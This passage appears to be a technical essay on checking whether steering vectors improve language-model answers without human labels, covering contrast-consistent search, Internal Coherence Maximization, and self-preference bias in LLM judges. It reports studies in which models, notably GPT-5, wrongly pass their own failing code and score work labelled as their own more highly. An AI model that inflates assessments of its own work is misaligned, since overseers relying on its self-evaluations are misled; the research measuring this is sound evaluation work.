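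The result depends on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable one, in which operations such as negation take little code. They also conjecture, with informal support, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but the mirror-image result doesn't depend on this conjecture.

People guess one another's preferences, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and infer that they can't come from observation alone. Preference comparisons rely on one such assumption, that a person who picks an answer prefers it. The definition of $W$ builds this in by counting which answer people say is better. One human comparison therefore provides information about $W$ that a method without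 any assumptions about people can't get from model outputs. $W$ doesn't measure whether the chosen answer is good for the person.

### Contrast-consistent search and the sign problem

Truth might be easier to find without labels than preference, because true statements obey rules of logic. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used one of these rules in a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS turns a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word doesn't dominate the activations. A probe, which is a small classifier, then turns each activation into a number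 $p$ between 0 and 1 that should represent the probability that the text is true.

Training looks for the probe with the lowest average loss over the questions, where the loss for one question is

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, since a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would satisfy the first term perfectly. To answer a question, the probe combines the two numbers into

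$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\big]$$

and answers "yes" if $\tilde p$ is above 0.5.

Suppose $p(x^+) = 0.9$ and $p(x^-) = 0.2$. The loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, and $\tilde p$ is 0.85, so the answer is "yes". If we exchange the two probabilities, the loss is still 0.05, but $\tilde p$ is 0.15 and the answer is "no". Exchanging the probabilities always leaves both terms of the loss unchanged and turns $\tilde p$ into $1 - \tilde p$. A probe that gets every question right can therefore have the same loss as one that gets every question wrong.

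Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the CCS loss doesn't determine which side is true. They scored each set of predictions both ways round and kept the higher accuracy. Scored this way, CCS averaged 71.2% across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. A probe with 71% accuracy has 29% when its predictions are reversed, which is almost the gap between the two worlds above. Clark settles the same ambiguity in AntiPaSTO with a small validation set, but the ambiguity returns when researchers compare several judges only with one another.

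In principle, one can tell without labels which of a truth probe's two groups contains the true statements. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. Burns and colleagues describe this check but did not use it for their reported accuracy, and it needs a model that handles joined statements correctly. A ranking of answers offers no such check by itself, because reversing every comparison in a consistent ranking gives another consistent ranking, with the worst answer on top.

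Knowing the sign would still not show that the probe tracks truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that CCS can reach its lowest possible loss with a feature unrelated to truth. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, setting $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes both terms of the loss zero, and the probe's prediction is then $h$. The proof shows that such a solution exists, but not that a simple probe could represent it or that training would find it.

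Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training does find. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and two simpler unsupervised methods did so almost perfectly. In another version, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert on reviews, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" matched.

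If CCS were applied to claims that one answer is better than another, the probe could end up tracking what one kind of reader likes, or which answer sounds more confident. Either could be as consistent as the preference the developer wanted to measure. The loss would be low in each case, so the developer could not tell from it that the probe had learned the wrong feature.

### The objection from pretraining

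The two-worlds argument assumes that the model's scores would be the same whatever people preferred. This is hard to believe of a language model, because its training text includes reviews, complaints, style guides, and arguments about whether answers were good. If people generally disliked short answers, much of that text would be different, and so would the model trained on it. On this view, worlds A and B would produce the same scores only by coincidence, so the scores are evidence about what people prefer.

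The best support for this objection comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a dataset using only a pretrained model, one that has had no further training on human feedback. For preferences, each item contains a query, two responses, and the claim that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. The method has to label the claim true or false. It searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

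$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled items}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

where $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ is its label, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model has learned. The contradictions are cases such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. Without that term, the search on preference data nearly always collapsed into giving every item the same label.

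Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds the set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. It picks another item, which may already have a label, and the model chooses the more likely label with the other labelled items in its prompt.
3. It resolves contradictions by trying the consistent combinations and keeping the one with the best score.
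4. It accepts the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it accepts the change with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and, over time, with the number of steps.

The labels can then serve as training data. ICM isn't a steering method, but one could use its labels to fit a steering vector, as SIMS does with rankings.

Flipping every label would leave the number of contradictions unchanged, so the choice between a set of labels and its opposite has to come from the wording of the claims. Wen and colleagues give the example of two claims, that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. A pretrained model finds it more likely that both are true than that both are false, because it has learned how people use "harmless". The CCS loss includes nothing comparable. The wording also seems to help ICM recover from a bad start.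 On a test of truthfulness with Llama 8B, starting with only wrong labels reduced the accuracy moderately but didn't reverse the result.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels and on labels from other sources, then tested them on new items. The percentages below show how often each model gave the correct label.

| Task and model | ICM's labels | Reference or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
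|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions, 8B | 77.0 | 78.1 (reference) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions, 70B | 90.9 | 92.0 (reference) | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response, 70B | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 53.0 |

The last row covers preference. When the researchers asked the pretrained 70B model directly which response was better, it did no better than guessing, but ICM reached 68.0%. This is strong evidence that the pretrained model, unlike a method with no information about people, already contained information about their choices that the direct question didn't elicit.

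In the comparison with human labels, the correct answer for each test item was the majority vote of four people, while the human training labels came from one person per item. ICM therefore predicted a group's verdict slightly better than a model trained on individual verdicts, which are noisier. This doesn't show that ICM predicts people's preferences better than people do. The lead is also small for a test with 933 items, since chance in which items were selected could move either figure by about 1.5 points.

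A model can clearly outperform people on questions with a factual answer. Wen and colleagues had ICM guess which of two blog posts a man had written, and the resulting model was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the guesses could be checked against a fact. When a model predicts preferences, the correct answer is whatever people choose.

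ICM also worked on a larger commercial model, though less decisively. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of answers, then trained a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet on those labels. An assistant trained against that reward model scored about the same on average as one trained against a reward model with production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. These scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rather than from human judges. On a benchmark of preference pairs, the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM labels. A reward model trained on only 512 human labels fell behind the ICM one by 6%.

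Wen and colleagues also corrupted correct labels at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better than models prompted with the corrupted ones. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. If so, ICM's mistakes follow a pattern. That may be harmless for training, but it is a problem for verification, because patterned mistakes don't cancel out when a win rate is estimated by averaging over thousands of comparisons.

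### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", which was always the preferred poem. The instructions asked only which poem was better. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than random guessing.

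This is the two-worlds argument carried out as an experiment. For a second reader who dislikes poems about the sun, the pairs, instructions and model would be the same, so ICM would produce the same labels. Every label that is correct for one reader is wrong for the other, so the two accuracies must add up to 100%. If the labels had happened to favour sunny poems and been 80% accurate for the first reader, they would have been 20% accurate for the second.

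The poem task is unfair in that nobody could guess a stranger's fondness for the sun, and most preferences about a chatbot's answers are less arbitrary. But developers often steer toward preferences particular to a product or a group of users, such as the level of detail that one company's engineers like or the tone that suits patients at a certain clinic. These preferences are probably more arbitrary than general helpfulness and less arbitrary than the fondness for the sun, but the unlabelled data don't show how arbitrary they are. Telling the model about the sun would have solved the poem task, but someone would first have to know about that preference.

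### When another feature is easier to find

Even when a preference is well represented in the training text, a method that uses no labels may pick up something more prominent instead. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with tasks more realistic than adding random words to the end of a prompt. They compared CCS with several other probes and with repeated prompting, in which the model labels some examples and then sees those labels in the next round's prompt. They used repeated prompting instead of ICM because it takes less compute, citing earlier evidence that the two produce about equally accurate labels. They also tested methods trained on labels from a much easier task. None of the methods was reliable on all the tasks.

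In one test, Llama 3.1 8B chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. The researchers added a line saying that the user wasn't sure but that a professor had given a certain answer. They picked the professor's answer at random from the two solutions, so the line gave no information about which was correct. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the effect on accuracy depends on how prominent the distracting feature is in the model.

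Their next test used public statements, many of them by politicians, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked for political leaning, and nearly all of them still did when the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct. The exceptions combined many probes built from the main directions in which the activations varied.

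This weakens the defence based on ICM's results. The prompt's wording is supposed to determine which of its many learned ideas the model applies, but here most methods applied a different idea even though the wording was plain. ICM might have done better, since the experiment didn't include it, although repeated prompting failed on the political statements too. If anything, the results overstate how well the unsupervised probes work without labels, because the researchers chose each probe's sign by checking which one worked better on labelled data.

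Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the scores reveal when a question has no correct answer. Llama 3.1 70B scored a mixture of maths solutions and normative political claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, the maths solutions would get very high or very low scores and the political claims would fall in between. The researchers measured how much of the total variation in the scores came from the maths. This share would be close to 100% if the political claims all scored in the middle, and 50% if the two sets of scores looked alike. Every method that lacked labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that separated correct from incorrect maths solutions well. The researchers concede that the mixture is unrealistic and that some methods merely learned to tell maths from politics.

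For estimating a win rate, this overconfidence may matter more than the lost accuracy. A prompt on which people are evenly divided between two answers should contribute 0.5 to $W$, but a score that is as confident about contested claims as about arithmetic would count it as a clear win or loss. A steered model could then appear to win by a wide margin on prompts where people have no overall preference.

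Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes and mixing unsupervised training with labels from an easier task. Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither did so reliably.

They also warn that such failures can go unnoticed. Unsupervised methods are most useful where no one has correct labels, so developers tend to test them on other tasks, where labels exist and the model's most prominent idea is often the right one. A method that does well on those tasks may still follow the professor or the politics when it is used on the real one. It would still produce a full set of confident labels, and nobody would have correct ones to check them against. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where the first sign of trouble could be a catastrophe.

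Steering toward everyday preferences is easier to verify. A developer who wants to know whether people like shorter answers can show some people both versions and ask. When this data is missing, it is usually because someone wanted to save money, and paying for the comparisons would supply it. The data is harder to get when the answers are too long or technical for the available readers to compare.

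### What a prior can supply

A model's learned picture of human taste works as a prior, a reason to think world A more or less likely before any person has compared the answers. A simple calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose a model acts as the judge, and its choice matches a person's with probability $a$, whichever answer the person prefers. Let $J$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the steered answer. With enough comparisons,

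$$J = aW + (1-a)(1-W), \qquad \text{so} \qquad W - 0.5 = \frac{J - 0.5}{2a - 1}$$

as long as $a$ isn't exactly 0.5. Unlabelled data can determine $J$ as precisely as anyone likes. But the equation has two unknowns, and replacing $a$ with $1-a$ and $W$ with $1-W$ gives the same $J$, which is the sign problem again.

For ordinary notions such as helpfulness, pretraining gives good reason to believe that $a$ is above 0.5. In that case, if the judge picks the steered answer more than half the time, people do too. This also explains why a model's own rankings can be useful for finding a steering direction, since that only requires them to be right more often than wrong. For the poems about the sun, $a$ was about 0.5, so $J$ is about 0.5 whatever people prefer.

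A developer can't tell from the prior how large $a$ is. If the judge picks the steered answer 60% of the time, the win rate is about 0.63 when $a$ is 0.9, about 0.78 when $a$ is 0.68, and 1.0 when $a$ is 0.6. The developer could use the 68% that Wen and colleagues measured, but that figure came from people's votes on a particular set of responses. It may be wrong for steered answers, for other readers, or for tastes that have changed since the model's training text was written.

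Even the sign of the estimated preference depends on assuming that the judge errs equally often in both directions. Suppose people prefer the steered answer only 30% of the time. The judge agrees in 80% of those cases, but it also picks the steered answer in half of the cases where people prefer the original. It then picks the steered answer $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 59\%$ of the time, so the developer concludes that steering improved the answers when people usually prefer the originals. Steering could easily cause such a lopsided error by pushing the answers toward whatever the judge overvalues. To check whether it has, the developer needs people to choose between some of the same pairs of answers as the judge.

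## How accurate a model is when it judges its own outputs

That example used made-up error rates, but researchers have measured real ones for models that judge their own work. Most of this research concerns self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own output over an equally good one from another model. A model that chooses between its own steered and unsteered answers wrote both, so this bias partly cancels out.

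### Asking a model for a verdict

In a pairwise choice, the model reads a prompt with two answers and replies with the letter A or B. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, recorded each model's probabilities for the two letters, asked again with the answers swapped, and averaged the results. In their tests of three commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, swapping the answers changed more than 45% of the verdicts.

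The model can also score each answer separately. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges score answers from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then averaged the scores. A rubric instead breaks the verdict into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer avoids commas as instructed.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares pairwise choices, scores and rubrics on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise choices than with scores or rubrics. The paper suggests that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it appears next to another. But pairwise choice is also the format closest to the win rate $W$, which measures how often people pick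 one answer over another.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answers over another model's, but this doesn't separate bias from quality, because a strong model's answers are often better. Chen and colleagues give an example with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The difference suggests a small bias in one model or the other. Three outside models, whose combined verdict the researchers call the gold judgement, picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers.

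Chen and colleagues therefore measure bias as the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate in the gold judgements. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this kind of difference into two parts. Let $t$ be the share of comparisons that the judge's own answers truly win. Let $m$ be the probability that the judge favours its own answer when that answer is better, and $u$ the probability that it does so when its own answer is worse. The win rate that the judge reports for itself is

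$$R = t\,m + (1-t)\,u$$

and subtracting the true rate gives

$$R - t = \underbrace{(1-t)\,u}_{\text{unearned credit}} \;-\; \underbrace{t\,(1-m)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

Suppose a model's outputs truly win 60% of their comparisons. When the model is the judge, it picks its own output with probability 0.9 if that output is the true winner and 0.45 if it isn't. The model's reported win rate is then $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 72\%$. This is 12 percentage points too high, because the model counts losses as wins in 18% of all comparisons and wins as losses in 6%.

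A judge can also report the right win rate while making many mistakes. If the same model recognised its better answers only 70% of the time, it would miss 18 points of real wins, which would cancel the 18 points of wins it wrongly counted. It would report the correct win rate of 60%, even though 36% of its verdicts were wrong. A correct win rate on one set of answers is therefore weak evidence that the judge will be right on another.

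The size of the error also depends on how good the model's answers are. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45, a model that truly won 20% of comparisons would judge that it had won 54%, and one that truly won 90% would judge that it had won about 86%. The same judge therefore overstates the first win rate by 34 points and understates the second by more than 4.

A judge can overstate its own win rate without favouring itself. If it picks winners at random, it reports a win rate of about 50%, so if its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, it overstates its win rate by 42 points. This complicates one of the main findings of Chen and colleagues, that larger models have less self-preference. When they paired Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the 0.5B model overstated its win rate by 41.7 points and the 14B model by only 2.1.

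### An equally bad answer from another model

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control that separates self-preference from this kind of poor judgement. It works as follows:

1. Find the prompts on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's answer.
2. For each of these prompts, find other models whose answers also lost to the reference.
3. Have the judge compare the reference answer with its own bad answer, and then with each of the other bad answers.
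4. Subtract the average probability that it picks another model's bad answer from the probability that it picks its own.

If a judge errs only because a prompt is hard, it should make the same mistake no matter who wrote the bad answer. Self-preference is therefore better measured by how much more often the judge makes that mistake when the bad answer is its own.

The control included the answers Chen and colleagues collected for the Qwen models. The table below gives the average probability, in percent, that each judge picked a worse answer over the one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

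| Judge | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8 | 32.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

The smallest model was in effect choosing at random, which probably explains nearly all of its 41.7 points. The 32B model judged much more accurately, but it was twice as likely to pick a worse answer if it had written that answer itself. So by this measure, self-preference increases with size even though total error falls.

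Roytburg and colleagues ran the control on nine datasets with judges that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. Across 50 combinations of judge and dataset, subtracting the control reduced the judges' preference for their own bad answers by an average of 89.6%. This average excludes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of news summaries, where both judges preferred other models' bad summaries to their own. The paper describes the 89.6% figure inconsistently. The abstract ties it to the results that stay statistically significant, but the list of contributions gives it as the share of measured self-preference that evaluator uncertainty explains, which is the description the results support.

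Even this average somewhat overstates the reduction in self-preference. In some of the 50 combinations the reduction was more than 100%, because the judge preferred the other models' bad answers, and these cases offset others where a clear self-preference remained. Capping each reduction at 100% gives an average of about 85%. The excess self-preference stayed statistically significant in about half of the combinations. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B's preference for its own wrong answers fell from 65.4% to a still large 23.3 points above the control.

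The control is imperfect because two answers that lost to the same reference may not be equally bad. A strong judge's losing answers may be nearly right while those of weaker models are clearly worse, which would make the strong judge look more biased than it is. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only replacement answers with the same wrong final answer as the judge's, or only those from models with similar overall accuracy. Both restrictions gave broadly similar results with more noise. Judges were also about as uncertain over other models' bad answers as over their own, which supports the view that much of the error comes from difficulty with the prompt.

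Most of the error isn't self-preference, but it still affects win-rate estimates. The 7B judge in the table picked a worse answer about a third of the time, regardless of which model wrote it, so these errors remain when both answers come from the same model. Asking the judge to reason before deciding doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. For Qwen2.5 7B, the excess error from self-preference on maths problems was 9.4 points without written reasoning and 18.9 with it, while on MMLU it fell from 10.3 points to slightly below zero.

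### Where self-preference persists

Pombal and colleagues found larger effects in some newer models. They used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and asked each judge whether a program would pass a given test, which can be checked by running the program. They then divided the share of a judge's own failed tests that it wrongly marked as passed by the average share for models from unrelated families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

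| Judge | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

Gemma judged failed tests poorly but showed no sign of self-preference. GPT-5 was right in 97% of all its verdicts, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Although $u$ was large, the effect on GPT-5's own score was small because $1-t$ was small. Its programs failed only 337 of 5,685 tests, so wrongly passing 128 of those failures would add just over 2 percentage points to its pass rate.

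To test whether GPT-5's mistakes are just harder to spot than those of weaker models, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges in the study had assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. It was zero in the group with the clearest cases, which contained about a fifth of GPT-5's failures, because GPT-5 didn't wrongly pass any of its own failed tests there. They also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed, and the ratio ranged from 5.5 to 12.3. Other judges' ratios stayed high less consistently, and GPT-oss-120B's was close to 1 in the hardest group.

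These controls can't show why GPT-5 passes its own bad code. It may recognise the code as its own and judge it too leniently. Or it may misinterpret the problem in the same way when writing and checking the program, which wouldn't require any preference for its own work. The second explanation would still make self-assessment unreliable, since the model would be least able to detect errors on the problems where it makes them.

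Some evidence suggests that recognition is the cause. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judges correctly recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. The difference was smaller on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations (1.01 and 0.78), and smaller still on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09). However, recognition may not be the cause, because the outputs a model recognises probably also differ from its other outputs in length and style.

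*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference with writing style removed. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored one another's selections and their own from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that scored nearly everything alike, the advantage fell to 0.003 points. This suggests that self-preference depends heavily on style, although a list of story ingredients differs from a chatbot's answer in many other ways.

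In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label "your own selection" raised the average score by about 0.4 points compared with the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under that label.

Self-preference can also be negative. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored as nearly equal. They measured how often a model picked its own answer regardless of which answer came first, then subtracted a baseline from pairs written by other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative score, −0.229. In the table above, the same model was too lenient toward its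 own programs, so a correction that works for one kind of task could make judgments on another kind less accurate.

Yang and colleagues intend their baseline to remove a judge's general tastes in style and length. But their definition counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so the baseline measures how consistent a judge is when the order changes and reveals little about which styles it likes. A judge that likes bullet points and uses them in its own answers would still score above the baseline. When two models compete, whether to call this self-preference is partly a matter of definition. For steering, the taste for bullet points matters a great deal because it remains even when the judge has written both answers.

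### Two answers from the same model

Chen and colleagues write a judge's score for an answer as its true quality $Q$ plus the judge's bias $b$ toward that answer. For a steered answer $y_s$ and an unsteered answer $y_0$, the probability that the judge picks the steered one is

$$\sigma\big(\,[Q(y_s) - Q(y_0)] + [b(y_s) - b(y_0)]\,\big)$$

When the two answers come from different models, a judge with self-preference adds a bonus to only one of them. In steering, both answers are its own. Suppose the bias consists of a fixed bonus $c$ for the judge's own writing and a part $g$ that depends on some feature $f$ of the answer, such as its length. Then

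$$b(y_s) - b(y_0) = \big[c + g(f(y_s))\big] - \big[c + g(f(y_0))\big] = g(f(y_s)) - g(f(y_0))$$

If a model adds a fixed bonus when it scores its own outputs, the bonus cancels when the model compares its steered and unsteered outputs, however large it is. The comparison is still affected by any bias that varies with a feature of the output, and steering is usually meant to change such a feature.

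Suppose a steering vector shortens answers from 300 words to 100, and the judge scores each answer on quality, meaning what readers prefer, plus 0.3 points for every 100 words.

| | Unsteered, 300 words | Steered, 100 words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| Bonus for the judge's own writing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bonus for length | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Total | 2.9 | 2.7 | −0.2 |

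Readers prefer the steered answer $\sigma(0.4) = 60\%$ of the time, but the judge picks it only $\sigma(-0.2) = 45\%$ of the time, so the developer would wrongly conclude that steering made the answers worse. If a vector made answers 200 words longer and 0.4 points worse, the developer would make the opposite mistake, because the judge would pick the steered answers 55% of the time when readers preferred them only 40% of the time. The judge's bonus for its own writing has no effect in either case, although it would have given the model a 73% win rate against an equally good answer from another model.

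The studies described above all look for self-preference by comparing outputs from different models, so none of them confirms the cancellation for steered and unsteered answers. The cancellation is deduced from the formula, and it also depends on how the developer sets up the test.

If each version is compared with a third model, as in AlpacaEval, a judge's bias toward its own answers can hide part of the improvement from steering, though it doesn't reverse it. Suppose the third model's answers are as good as the unsteered ones, and an unbiased judge would give the unsteered version a 50% win rate and the steered version 60%. If the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of its own answers winning, these rates become 73% and 80%, so the measured gain shrinks from 10 points to 7. Rubric scoring can hide part of the improvement in a similar way. If steering raises the true share of satisfied criteria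 from 70% to 80%, but the judge also passes 38% of the unmet criteria in both versions, the measured share rises from about 81% to 88%.

The bonus must also be the same for both answers. If steering makes the text look less like the model's usual writing, an unsteered judge may recognise only the original as its own. In the example above, without any length bias, halving the bonus for the steered answer would reduce its win rate from 60% to about 48%. Labels could create the same imbalance. Based on the results of Chae and colleagues, a judge might favour an answer that the prompt describes as its own over one described as the output of a modified system. Neutral labels in random order avoid this, but the judge may still recognise its own writing. Steering the judge as well creates a separate problem because it can change the verdicts directly.

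Length is probably the clearest example of a feature whose effect doesn't cancel. Pombal and colleagues divided each judge's programs on LiveCodeBench into four groups by length. The self-preference ratio was 0.90 for the shortest group and 5.32 for the longest. The ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10 on HealthBench and showed no steady trend on IFEval. Where the ratio depends on length, the judge's bonus for its own writing would differ between a short steered answer and a long original.

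Familiarity may matter in the same way. Researchers measure it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that connects self-preference with perplexity and also notes that judges favour models that behave similarly to them. Pombal and colleagues found that familiarity wasn't the whole explanation, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the most predictable programs on LiveCodeBench. Steering toward an unusual tone would make the text less predictable to the unsteered model, while a vector that produces stock phrases could make it more predictable and so raise its score.

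Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that tone affects how a model judges its own answers. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same lively style, with little change in meaning, Llama 3.1 8B overstated its win rate by 7.2 points, down from 18.7. Part of the fall may have occurred because rewriting by a stronger model made the answers more equal in quality, since a poor judge overstates its win rate less when its true rate is closer to 50%. Still, a vector for warmth, formality or humour changes the kind of surface feature that the rewriting evened out. When a model ranks its own answers over several rounds, as in the prompt-ranking version of SIMS, a bias toward one of these features could affect every round.

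### What stood in for the truth

To measure a judge's bias, each of these studies needed something besides that judge's own verdict to determine which answers were better.

| Study | Standard for quality or correctness |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Three outside models, with a human check of 100 comparisons |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Answer keys and code tests; outside models for open-ended tasks |
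| Pombal and colleagues | Programs for IFEval and LiveCodeBench; a vote of five models for HealthBench |
| Yang and colleagues | Scores from two outside models, with a human check of 1,000 responses |
| Chae and colleagues | The pooled scores of all ten judges |

Yang and colleagues' "gold-standard-free" method avoids most human labelling, but it still relies on external labels in the form of scores from the two outside models. Those scores cost $77.81, while they estimate that human labelling would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Three human experts also checked whether answers with nearly equal scores were equal in quality. On deliberately difficult cases, the experts' grouping agreed with the scores for 79.8% of the pairs.

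Answer keys and code tests are the most reliable standards in the table, but they measure correctness, and people can prefer one correct answer to another. When other models supply the standard, any preference they share with the judge counts as quality. If the judge and the outside models all overrate long answers relative to readers, and to the same degree, the judge will appear unbiased. The choice of models also affects the result. On HealthBench, GPT-oss-120B showed no self-preference when its own vote was part of the standard, with a ratio of 1.00. When Pombal and colleagues excluded models in its family from the vote, the ratio rose to 1.26.

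Checking a judge against outside models has a serious limitation for steering. Outside models are well placed to expose a judge's bias toward its own writing because they don't share it, but this bias largely cancels out when the judge compares two of its own answers. A general preference for length or a certain tone still affects those comparisons, and outside models are more likely to share it.

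The human check by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of how precise these measurements can be. Their three outside models agreed with people on 74% of 100 comparisons between Llama 3.1 70B and 8B. The win rates were closer, at 66% according to the models and 63% according to people. That 3-point difference is still larger than the 2.1 points of self-preference the paper reports for Qwen2.5 14B, and with only 100 comparisons, the human figure has a margin of error of about 9 points.

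## What happens when the judge is steered too

The judges in those studies were all unsteered. A model that assesses its own steered answers can judge them with the steering off, as in the prompt-ranking version of SIMS, or with it still on. It can also report on its own state while steered, such as whether something is interfering with its processing. If the steering stays on during judging, the vector may change the verdict as well as the answer, so a higher score may only mean that the model grades more leniently.

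### Two judges and two sets of answers

A developer can separate these effects by having both versions of the model judge both sets of answers. Let $S_{ja}$ be the average score, where $j$ is 1 for the steered judge and 0 for the unsteered one, and $a$ is 1 for the steered answers and 0 for the originals. If each version scores only its own answers, the developer sees only $S_{00}$ and $S_{11}$. The difference between them has two parts:

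$$S_{11} - S_{00} = \underbrace{(S_{01} - S_{00})}_{\text{new answers, same judge}} + \underbrace{(S_{11} - S_{01})}_{\text{same answers, new judge}}$$

The table gives three invented cases, with scores out of 10.

| Invented case | Unsteered judge, original answers | Unsteered judge, steered answers | Steered judge, original answers | Steered judge, steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
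| More generous judge | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Different taste | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
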